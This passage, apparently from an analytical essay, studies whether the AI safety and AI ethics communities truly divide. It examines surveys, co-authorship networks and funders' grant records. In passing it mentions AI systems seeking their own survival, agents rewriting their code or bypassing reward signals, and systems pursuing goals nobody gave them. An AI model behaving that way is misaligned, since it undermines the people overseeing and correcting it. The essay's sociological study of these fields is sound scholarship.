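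The differences are large, but they are based on few safety researchers. Every figure in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. Field also had no separate category for ethics researchers, so the table compares safety researchers with the rest of machine learning. An ethics researcher might reject both outlooks and say that the danger lies in the company that owns the system.

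Field then looked at how well respondents knew ideas from safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the claim that capable systems will tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival, whatever their final goals. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who were not. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises.

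There are reasons to doubt this. The concern may have come before the knowledge, since people who already worry about losing control are the most likely to read about it. The link is also weak in places. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field's own experiment also gives the theory little support. Each participant read a randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news story about AI. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the passages had an effect.

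That stubbornness supports the view that researchers' beliefs came before the money. If neither a short reading nor weeks of organised argument changes people's views much, funders probably find believers more often than they create them. However, a five-minute reading reveals little about the effect of spending a year among safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came through a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which provides arguments, colleagues and support together. A survey taken afterwards cannot show which of these persuaded them.

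In Field's survey, about 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 9% worked on AI safety. This gap is a problem for any simple version of the belief explanation, because it shows that mild agreement isn't enough to decide a career.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used three language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and 2026. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, kept the 7,526 pairs that contradicted each other, and looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed. About 40% of the root disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values.

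Koçak and colleagues compare Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who thinks the risks are manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of AI is impossible. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Koçak and colleagues say the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise supports the same conclusion.

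But LeCun is not an AI ethics researcher, and the podcast's optimists don't represent the AI ethics community. The argument that people already harmed by AI should come first is largely about values, and comparing optimists with pessimists about extinction hardly addresses it. When Koçak and colleagues applied their method to AI companionship, disagreements about values made up about a third of the total, though the sample was small. The split between safety and ethics may therefore last longer than the one between safety researchers and sceptical engineers, which looks like a dispute over forecasts that events could settle.

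### Who was there before the money

The best evidence for the belief explanation is that people were working on each subject before large funders arrived, as the table shows.

| Community | Already at work | First large funding |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Bostrom, who introduced "existential risk" in 2002 and published *Superintelligence* in 2014; Yudkowsky, writing on the goals of advanced AI by 2004 | July 2015: the Future of Life Institute's round of about $7 million |
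| AI ethics | O'Neil, from 2011; Hardt and Barocas, whose workshop met in December 2014 | No single date; by 2018 Google and Facebook Research were helping to fund FAT* |

Early safety writers made the field's central argument long before 2015. As Roytburg and Miller summarise it, Bostrom held that superintelligence could turn out so well or so badly that alignment research had to come first. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. On the ethics side, O'Neil left her job, which was close to the opposite of following the money. Bo and colleagues trace both fields back further, to safety engineering and the social study of technology, where they cite work from the 1980s.

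So the 2015 grants cannot have created either concern. They also cannot explain why Bostrom and O'Neil, years earlier, picked such different subjects.

The chronology is weaker evidence for this view than it first seems, because the people in the table had different interests but there is little sign that they were in dispute. O'Neil at first knew of no one else studying her questions, and Amodei and colleagues were still polite about fairness research in 2016, after the first large safety grants. Researchers were working on different subjects before the money arrived, but the hostility between them came later.

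Smaller sums also came earlier. The Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with advanced AI, published Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, and it needed money to operate. A table of pioneers is also subject to survivorship bias. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are famous partly because donors later built a field on their ideas, while people with equally strong beliefs about some unfunded danger have been forgotten.

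Above all, even if funding came after the disagreement, it could still determine who stayed in the field. Even if every applicant to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round sincerely feared uncontrollable AI, only 37 teams won grants, and many of the others presumably went back to work they could get paid for. The choice of winners would then have strongly influenced the field's size, methods and leading figures, although nobody had changed their mind for money.

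Both explanations can therefore be right about different stages. Belief seems the better explanation for why the first few dozen people chose their problems, but it is a weaker explanation for how that small group grew into two professions.

### Whether the two sides compete for the same resources

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* gave a prominent platform to the complaint that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes them urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The argument assumes a fixed supply of attention or resources, two possibilities that the Effective Altruism Forum post *Attention on existential risk from AI* distinguishes. Safety researchers usually answer that concern about one danger makes people more alert to others, as in the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements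 not substitutes*.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's stories were all about AI as an existential threat, another's about immediate harms such as bias, and the third's about benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

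The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing such harms, though the third experiment found only weak evidence of this increase.

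The exception is the second experiment, where the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.051) after a correction for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi were testing. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, where people in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

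The result is evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one risk from AI. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a sustained campaign, because participants saw a handful of headlines once. It is also not direct evidence about researchers' careers. A participant could rate every risk nine out of ten, but a foundation cannot give the same dollar to two projects, and a university department with one vacancy can hire a fairness researcher or an alignment researcher, but not both.

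A safety grant takes money from ethics research only if the funder would otherwise have spent it there. This can happen when an agency has one fixed budget for AI and society, but not when an effective altruist is choosing between AI safety and malaria nets. Public concern could still affect these choices indirectly, for instance if politicians who keep hearing about extinction write it into the next call for proposals. Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public rather than funders, so their results don't directly show how grants are awarded.

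## Whether there are two camps at all

Both explanations so far, money and belief, depend on AI researchers really having split in two. Bristow and colleagues doubt that they did. They call the split a "false binary" that traditional and social media exaggerate. They also fear a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who keep hearing that there are two sides may feel they have to join one.

### The case that the camps are a caricature

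The stereotypical ethics researcher cares about bias and inequality, blames them more on society than on code, dismisses recent AI progress as hype and rejects effective altruism. The stereotypical safety researcher is an effective altruist who worries about human extinction, treats it as a technical problem and thinks recent AI progress is real.

Bristow and colleagues object that the stereotypes bundle questions that people can answer separately. Someone can think that chatbots are a major advance and also that the companies selling them have too much power. They list nine such questions. Even with only two possible answers to each, there would be 512 combinations, and the stereotypes describe two of them. They concede that answers tend to go together, but many people fit neither stereotype. Their examples include security professionals, open-source developers and "e/acc" supporters, who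 want AI built faster. The political left and right both include people who fear uncontrollable AI and people who dismiss the idea.

They also list points on which ethics and safety researchers agree. Both groups think technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously, support many of the same regulations, and worry that flaws built into AI now will be hard to remove later.

However, the caricature seems to exaggerate differences that do exist. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the deepest one may be about whether anyone could build an AI that nobody can control. Values differ too. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

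Their evidence comes from published arguments and social media posts, so it can't show how many researchers match either stereotype. They withheld some references to protect individuals, and they thanked their many advisers without naming them because the topic was too sensitive, which suggests that the hostility, at least, was real.

There is also some evidence that certain opinions tend to be held together. Field found two such outlooks in a survey, but did not look at ethics researchers separately.

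### What counts as AI safety

Much safety research has nothing to do with extinction, which is another reason to doubt the split. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They searched two large academic indexes for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and found others by starting from 11 influential papers. From the resulting 2,783 candidates, they discarded any that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive or applied only to one narrow use.

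The remaining papers dealt with eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, for instance a classifier that fails because some training examples are mislabelled. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, such as an agent that rewrites its own code or bypasses its reward signal. The few papers about extinction were in this group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering. They worry that defining it by existential risk shuts out people who would otherwise contribute.

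The review's search terms partly decided this result. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, and an engineer who makes classifiers tolerate bad labels may never have met anyone from the AI safety community. The review also left out online forums, where much of that community publishes, and its search ended in November 2023. It shows that AI safety is a broad subject, but not that the community is broad.

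In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask which definition of the field would be best. They favour a very broad definition, under which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By this standard, Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face-analysis products is safety research.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat bias and privacy as marginal. They find two narrower definitions in use. One limits the field to catastrophes caused by future systems, and the other to the methods of safety engineering.

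Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the first definition separates problems that share a cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. The second definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, which has been central to the field from the start. They add that adopting either definition would probably make the field worse at reducing harm, because it would rule out some useful projects before anyone had compared them with the rest.

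One of their examples shows how a definition could sort people. Two teams run similar experiments on present-day models, but only one says the results will help control dangerous future systems. Under the catastrophic definition, only that team has done safety research, although the experiments are equally informative. People who already believe in the danger are the most likely to make such a claim, so a funder or reviewer who required it would select for believers and might lead a few others to make a claim they doubt.

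A broader field might neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on them would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced the most harm. This reply assumes that people can agree on how to weigh a small chance of extinction against thousands of unfair loan refusals, which is much of what the two communities disagree about.

Even the broad definition does not cover all of AI ethics. Some ethics researchers ask who may legitimately hold power over others, or whether people are owed an explanation for its own sake, and neither question is mainly about reducing harm. The argument is also about how the field should be organised. As a description of how researchers behave now, the paper supports the view that there is a divide.

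The split may instead be real but closing. In their 2026 comparison of the two literatures, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to represent the meaning of each title and abstract as a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. Ethics and safety papers grew more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards ethics. Part of the change may be superficial, since AI writing tools could be making all abstracts sound alike.

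Ethics and safety researchers still use different methods. Ethics researchers often involve people in designing the systems that affect them, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor models' written reasoning, a method that did not appear in the ethics papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose papers in a way that could not have revealed a large middle group. They took 1,770 ethics papers from FAccT and a sister conference, AIES, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from safety-minded laboratories and researchers. They left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer line of work that tries to bring social science into safety research. Because they sorted the papers into two groups first, they could compare the groups but not count the people who belong to both.

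### Counting who works with whom

People can share opinions and topics without ever working together. Roytburg and Miller looked at collaboration directly, in a study released in December 2025 and presented at the IASEAI conference. They proceeded in five steps:

- They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four conferences covered AI in general and five covered language processing. The other three were FAccT, AIES and SaTML, which is about secure and trustworthy machine learning.
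- They searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact". This left 11,831 papers.
- A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged from the title and abstract whether each paper was mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.
- They gave each paper a score, *s* / (*s* + *e*), where *s* is the number of safety terms it matched and *e* the number of ethics terms. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. A paper that matched "reward hacking", "honesty" and "gender bias" would score 2/3 and count as mixed.
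- They scored authors in the same way across all their papers, and drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Their main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join two researchers in the same group. For example, five safety researchers and five ethics researchers might have 12 links among them: six between safety researchers, four between ethics researchers, and two across the groups. Homophily would then be 10 out of 12, or 83%. That figure has to be compared with what chance would produce. Ten people can form 45 pairs, 20 of them within a group, so random links would give a homophily of about 44% on average.

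In the real network, homophily, the share of links between researchers on the same side, was 83.1%. Safety researchers shared 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers shared 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. If links formed regardless of side, but each side kept its total number of links, homophily would be about 51%.

Roytburg and Miller also linked papers that shared an author. Homophily was lower there, at 71.2%, which they attribute to a small number of people who write with both sides. When they removed the 400 most connected authors from the author network, homophily rose to 90.7%, so well-connected people seem to account for a disproportionate share of the work across the divide.

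### Problems with the labels

The study labels 51% of the authors in its network as mixed, which is hard to reconcile with two sealed communities. But one stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed, and so is one safety paper plus one ethics paper. If each author drew two papers at random from the collection, about 59% would be mixed (1 − 0.446² − 0.459²), and the share would be higher for authors with more papers. The actual 51% is below that baseline, so authors do tend to stick to one side, though many do not.

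Roytburg and Miller must have dropped this mixed half from the 83.1% calculation or assigned each mixed author to one side, because the figure follows from the safety and ethics groups alone. For every link between a safety and an ethics researcher, 73.5% implies 2.77 links within safety, and 68.2% implies 2.14 within ethics. That makes 4.92 of every 5.92 links within groups, which matches the 83.1%.

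The second seems more likely. Under the published rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have co-written one of these papers, because the paper would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. Yet the calculation includes links between the two groups, so "safety researcher" here probably means someone whose papers are mostly about safety. The statement that over four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused" on one field is too strong.

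Co-authors also influence each other's labels. Two people who wrote all their papers together get identical scores, whatever their private interests. To test whether chance could explain the result, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among the authors, which destroys this automatic agreement. Some of the gap between the real and shuffled networks therefore comes from the labelling method. They could have avoided this by scoring each co-author only on papers written without the other.

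The keywords are rough. In a test on 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the keywords caught 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but they also flagged 41% of the papers that weren't about safety and 56% of those that weren't about ethics. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers, and two human annotators agreed with it on 109 and 113 of 120 decisions. But the safety and ethics scores still came from the keywords. The safety list includes "explainability", which ethics researchers have long studied, and "validation", which could appear in almost any technical paper.

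### How far apart the groups are

Researchers who have never written together may still be connected through co-authors. A co-author is one step away, a co-author's co-author is two, and so on. The table shows the share of pairs Roytburg and Miller found to be connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
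| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics author is slightly more likely to reach a given safety author than another ethics author. This looks more like a fairly well-connected safety group and a looser ethics group than two tight camps, which would make sense if AI ethics brings together people from several disciplines. Within seven steps, the chance that two authors from opposite groups are connected no longer differs from the average for pairs within a group by a statistically significant amount.

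Roytburg and Miller instead emphasise a comparison with chance. When they shuffled the labels, 21.5% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five steps, compared with 16.9% in the real data. But 21.5% is also higher than the 19.3% average for pairs within the same group. One possible reason is that the shuffling gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who may have more connections. Shuffling only among the pure authors would give about 18.6%, reducing the shortfall from 4.6 percentage points to 1.7.

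### Whether a few people hold the field together

The study's most alarming claim is that contact between the groups depends on very few people, but most of this concentration has nothing to do with the divide between safety and ethics. The 1% of authors with the most connections lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, and on 52.9% when those labels are shuffled. In a network where some people have far more co-authors than others, many routes between any two groups will pass through those people.

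In a second comparison, Roytburg and Miller kept each author's number of links the same but connected them to random people. The next table shows the share of paths that pass through the top 5% of authors, before and after Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected people.

| Authors removed | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
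| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Connectivity fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 in the shuffled one and 59 in the rewired one. The paper says connectivity falls much faster in the real network than in the comparisons, but these figures show the opposite.

They also report that the share of traffic carried by the top 1% fell to zero after 100 authors were removed, as it did in both comparison networks. One per cent of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so the most likely explanation is that all of them were among the 100 removed. The figure measures how much traffic those people carried, and others still connected the two communities after they were gone. In *Closing the Gap*, the blogger bradleclerc misread the zero as meaning that the communities would be "completely disconnected".

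A single community can also depend on a few people to connect it. For *What holds AI safety together?*, social science doctoral students mapped 200 safety papers by 1,815 authors. Over 95% of the authors belonged to one connected network, held together by a small group who had worked at more than one institution. The students warn that including different papers could change their map. One reader pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme, had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the students sampled.

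Roytburg and Miller's collection also leaves out journals, preprints, company reports, forum posts and many workshops, and the network drops the 78% of authors who had only one paper. These omissions could bias the result in either direction. People who publish mainly on safety forums probably have few ethics co-authors, so including them would make the divide look wider. Including workshops on shared problems might make it look narrower.

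### How strong the separation is

The separation in direct collaboration is real, because the labels would have to be very wrong for a true figure near 51% to appear as 83.1%. But it is far from complete. About one in four of the safety researchers' counted links, and almost one in three of the ethics researchers', were with the other camp. The evidence for separation beyond direct co-authors is weak.

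It is also unclear whether 83.1% is unusual. bradleclerc compares it with Brazilian science, where 35.2% of collaborations crossed disciplines, but such percentages depend on how finely one divides the disciplines. A better comparison would apply the same method to two neighbouring fields whose researchers are not at odds, such as computer vision and language processing. If their homophily were also about 83%, the gap between ethics and safety would look like ordinary specialisation. Roytburg and Miller did not make this comparison.

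The study also cannot show whether the groups are drifting apart, because its homophily figure pools all the years. The yearly number of papers in the collection rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

The network cannot show what caused the divide, because it contains no information about anyone's grants, employer or beliefs. Two researchers may never have written together because no funder would pay for a joint project, because one thinks the other's subject is imaginary, or because they live on different continents and have never met. The network would look the same in each case. The data also begin in 2020, when both communities already had their own funders, so they cannot show whether the separate funding or the divide came first. People have nevertheless inferred causes from the network. Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide to separate conferences, funding streams and academic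 departments, reasoning that the two literatures overlap too much for ideas alone to explain it, and bradleclerc mostly blames funding.

Roytburg and Miller have published their code and filtered data, so someone could test for conversion by adding the dates when the 2,328 mixed authors won grants or changed jobs.

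## What private funders paid for and asked of applicants

Grant records are a more direct test of money's effect than co-authorship, because funders write down whom they chose and what they were looking for. Donors close to effective altruism, above all Open Philanthropy, paid for research on controlling advanced AI. Older American foundations such as Ford and MacArthur gave much smaller sums for work on bias, rights and accountability, usually to organisations that combine research with campaigning.

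Both kinds of funder gave recipients a good deal of freedom after choosing them. They did most of their filtering earlier, when they decided whom to look for and what applicants had to promise.

### The AI Fellowship, 2018 to 2022

Open Philanthropy's fellowship for doctoral students is a good place to look for boundary researchers because the funder published a profile of every winner. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) lists four criteria: academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making "the long-term, large-scale impacts of AI" a central focus of research. Open Philanthropy repeated these criteria for every later class.

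The fourth criterion reflects a belief that AI could change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, so a student who expected AI to entrench inequality for generations could honestly claim to meet it. Fellows had "a broad mandate" to work out which research was most valuable, and Open Philanthropy planned to bring them together once or twice a year so that they would become a community.

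The table counts the fellows whose profiles gave fairness, equity or effects on society as a research interest.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows profiled | Fairness or social harm | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | over 180 | 7 | 1 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | over 175 | 8 | 3 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | over 380 | 10 | 1 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | not given | 11 | 0 | $1,840,000 |
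| Total | | 41 | 6 | $8,710,000 |

In the first class, Aditi Raghunathan wanted to make machine learning provably reliable and fair. Three of the eight students in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) had similar interests. Julius Adebayo listed bias and fairness next to robustness, Lydia T. Liu studied how algorithms affect different groups over time, and Pratyusha Kalluri hoped for a "radical and equitable AI future". Frances Ding, whom Open Philanthropy (2020) profiled a year later, wanted AI to have equitable social effects. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) adds Meena Jagadeesan, who worked on fairness in decisions that have several stages. (Open Philanthropy announced four fellows that year but profiled five.)

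That makes six of 41, or about 15%. Two others are borderline. Aidan Gomez took a "humanist stance" on the uses of machine learning, and Peter Henderson worked partly on law and government. Counting both would raise the share to about 20%.

Moritz Hardt, who had co-organised the 2014 fairness workshop, advised Liu, Ding, Jagadeesan and a fourth fellow, Smitha Milli, whose profile was about value alignment. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the six researchers who wrote the 2016 list of safety problems, also advised Ding and Jagadeesan. These two had a supervisor from each community, which made them boundary researchers by almost any standard, and the largest safety funder paid for their doctorates.

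The fellowship included boundary researchers only if they were technical. Open Philanthropy described all the winners as machine learning researchers, and none was a lawyer or a sociologist. A student planning three years of interviews with benefit claimants would have struggled to show the required technical knowledge, whatever her views on the long term. Whittaker's argument about dependence on companies implied the same division between technical and critical work within AI ethics.

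None of the eleven students in the last class, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022), mentioned fairness. That could easily be chance. If the six profiles that mentioned fairness had been randomly distributed among all 41, the last class would have had none about 13% of the time. The change in vocabulary is less likely to be chance. Seven of the eleven profiles in 2022 used some form of the word "align", such as "aligning" or "alignment", compared with three of the 30 before them. A random distribution would put at least seven of those ten profiles in the last class about once in 800 tries.

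One reason may be that earlier grants had begun to produce applicants. Three of the 2022 fellows had worked or interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an early recipient of Open Philanthropy's money, and the centre's head, Stuart Russell, advised a fourth. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, funded researchers similarly train the newcomers who later compete for funds. But the students may have gone to the centre because they already cared about alignment.

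The profiles can't show how hard it was for a fairness student to win. In the four classes with published application numbers, more than 1,100 students applied and 30 won. If fairness students made up 15% of the winners, that would mean Open Philanthropy favoured them if they were 5% of applicants, but disfavoured them if they were 30%.

### The end of the Future Fund

When Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. People who had hired staff or left jobs because they expected a grant had to find other money. Others had already received their grants, but that money might have belonged to FTX's customers. The Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, said it would return its $1.25 million.

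Other donors replaced only some of the lost money at first. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* lists several grantmakers that started in 2023. Four of them planned to give a total of $8.5 million to $9.7 million that year, but some of this was for other causes and it was unclear how much was new money.

The field therefore depended more heavily on Open Philanthropy. For 2024, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates its safety grants at $63.6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $13.2 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, gave $4 million. A safety researcher whom Open Philanthropy turned down had few large alternatives, so any preference among its staff would matter more.

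The collapse also damaged the reputation of effective altruism, and probably that of safety research, though the damage did not stop the funding for long. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) says the movement had been "nearly discredited". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, conceded in Smith's interview *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that the label has "a lot of baggage". A boundary researcher with a Future Fund grant on her CV may have had to justify it to ethics colleagues, though evidence of this is hard to find.

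### How large safety funding became

By its own count, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it said it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than the $336 million AlgorithmWatch had earlier reported as the funder's total for safety research.

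Outside counts differ. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory for grant seekers, gives $400 million for 2025. The next table shows what each figure covers.

| Year | Amount | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $63.6 million | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* | An outside estimate of AI safety grants |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving | Commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |
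| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving | The same categories |
| 2025 | about $400 million | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* | 226 public grants from two of its funds |
| 2026 | over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving | A forecast for the same categories as its earlier figures |

Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024 is more than two and a half times the outside estimate, probably because the outside estimate leaves out unpublished grants and some field-building. Comparing the outside estimate for 2024 with Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 would suggest that spending grew more than fivefold, when on a consistent count it roughly doubled.

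AI safety also takes a growing share of Coefficient Giving's spending. According to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), it gave over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, so about a third went to AI safety. Smith reports that it was on track to give $2 billion in total in 2026, so AI safety's share looked likely to reach half.

The other safety funders are growing too. The entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. Several of the 2026 figures are rough. The *Bulletin* got its figure of $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, by doubling the growth in its giving over the first half of the year. If the estimates are about right, Coefficient Giving's share of the total will fall from almost three-quarters to a little over half.

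### What safety funders asked for

Open Philanthropy's later calls were narrower than its fellowship. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the funder asked machine learning researchers to prepare for systems that "might pursue goals that no one gave them" and hurt people as a result. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited policy projects that reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Grants typically ran from $200,000 to $2 million a year, and academics, nonprofits and independent researchers in any country could apply.

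A call for proposals can produce conversion without anyone asking for it. Under the fellowship's criteria, the researcher who wants to know why language models give worse answers to people with poor English could have described her interest as she liked. To answer the 2025 call, she would do best to present the problem as a flaw in training on human ratings. That may well be true, and her experiments might not change at all. But her plan to talk to users would do little for the application, so she has a reason to drop it.

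Many grant recipients never respond to a call for proposals. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The funder says it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation, so that he could set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

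Such speed is useful if powerful AI may be a few years away, as many of its staff believe. It also favours people whose work the grantmakers can judge quickly. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker for technical safety at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a forum comment that a shortage of staff had held back its grants, although he had also found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. In 2026 staff time was still the main limit on how much Coefficient Giving could do. A grantmaker with little time can assess another interpretability proposal more easily than one that combines interpretability with fieldwork in a housing office. If this often affects decisions, mixed projects will lose out even when everybody involved likes them.

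### The foundations behind AI ethics

Timnit Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after Google ended her employment. The institute had raised $3.7 million from funders including the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021). DAIR's launch announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), also lists the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations.

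Their stated aims have little in common with Open Philanthropy's:

- The Ford Foundation (2021) paid for research "by and for the benefit of marginalized communities".
- MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, wanted research "free from corporate constraints", as he put it in DAIR's announcement.
- Kapor's chief executive, Allison Scott, stressed "action-oriented research to drive advocacy in tech".
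- The president of Open Society, Mark Malloch-Brown, hoped to see accountability and fairness "baked into future AI projects".
- Rockefeller set out to "combat bias" in AI around the world. In Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022), it announced nearly $200,000 for DAIR and $300,000 for Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers.

In all five statements, AI is a matter of who holds power and who gets hurt. None contains a warning that AI might escape human control or a request for better ways to train a model. A technical fairness researcher could qualify under some of them, but an alignment researcher would find nothing to apply for.

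The same foundations supported the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. The League uses art, research and policy work to draw attention to harmful AI, and runs a service where people can report harm. The Heising-Simons Foundation (2023), a California family foundation, gave it money for "a cultural movement towards equitable and accountable AI". The table lists the main grants to both organisations for which the foundations have published exact amounts.

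| Recipient | Funder | Approved | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR | Ford Foundation | October 2021 | $1,000,000 |
| DAIR | Ford Foundation | August 2023 | $1,100,000 |
| DAIR | MacArthur Foundation | 2025 | $800,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | June 2019 | $212,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | April 2020 | $121,330 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | August 2020 | $78,670 |
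| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | May 2021 | $570,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | August 2023 | $1,330,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Heising-Simons Foundation | 2023 | $400,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | October 2025 | $710,144 |

Ford's grants to the league in 2021 and 2023 come to $1.9 million, and three earlier ones bring the total to $2.3 million. The last grant may not be new money. The league had just moved to a new fiscal sponsor, the charity that handles its money, so the odd sum of $710,144 may be the unspent part of the 2023 grant being transferred. Ford's true total is therefore between $2.3 million and $3.0 million over about six years.

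Ford called most of this "core support", which a recipient can spend on salaries or rent as well as on projects. The MacArthur Foundation gave both organisations "flexible support" between 2021 and 2023. A funder that supports a whole organisation has little need to dictate its research topics, because it has already chosen people who share its aims. These grants fit the explanation that funders chose like-minded researchers better than the explanation that funding changed researchers' views.

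Funding that recipients can spend freely can still make them careful about what they say. In a newspaper article that Tech Brew quotes, Gebru wrote that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy, and that antagonising a possible funder would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own. For that reason, DAIR planned to earn part of its income from consulting. Gebru describes pressure on what critics can say about the rich, not pressure to avoid safety research.

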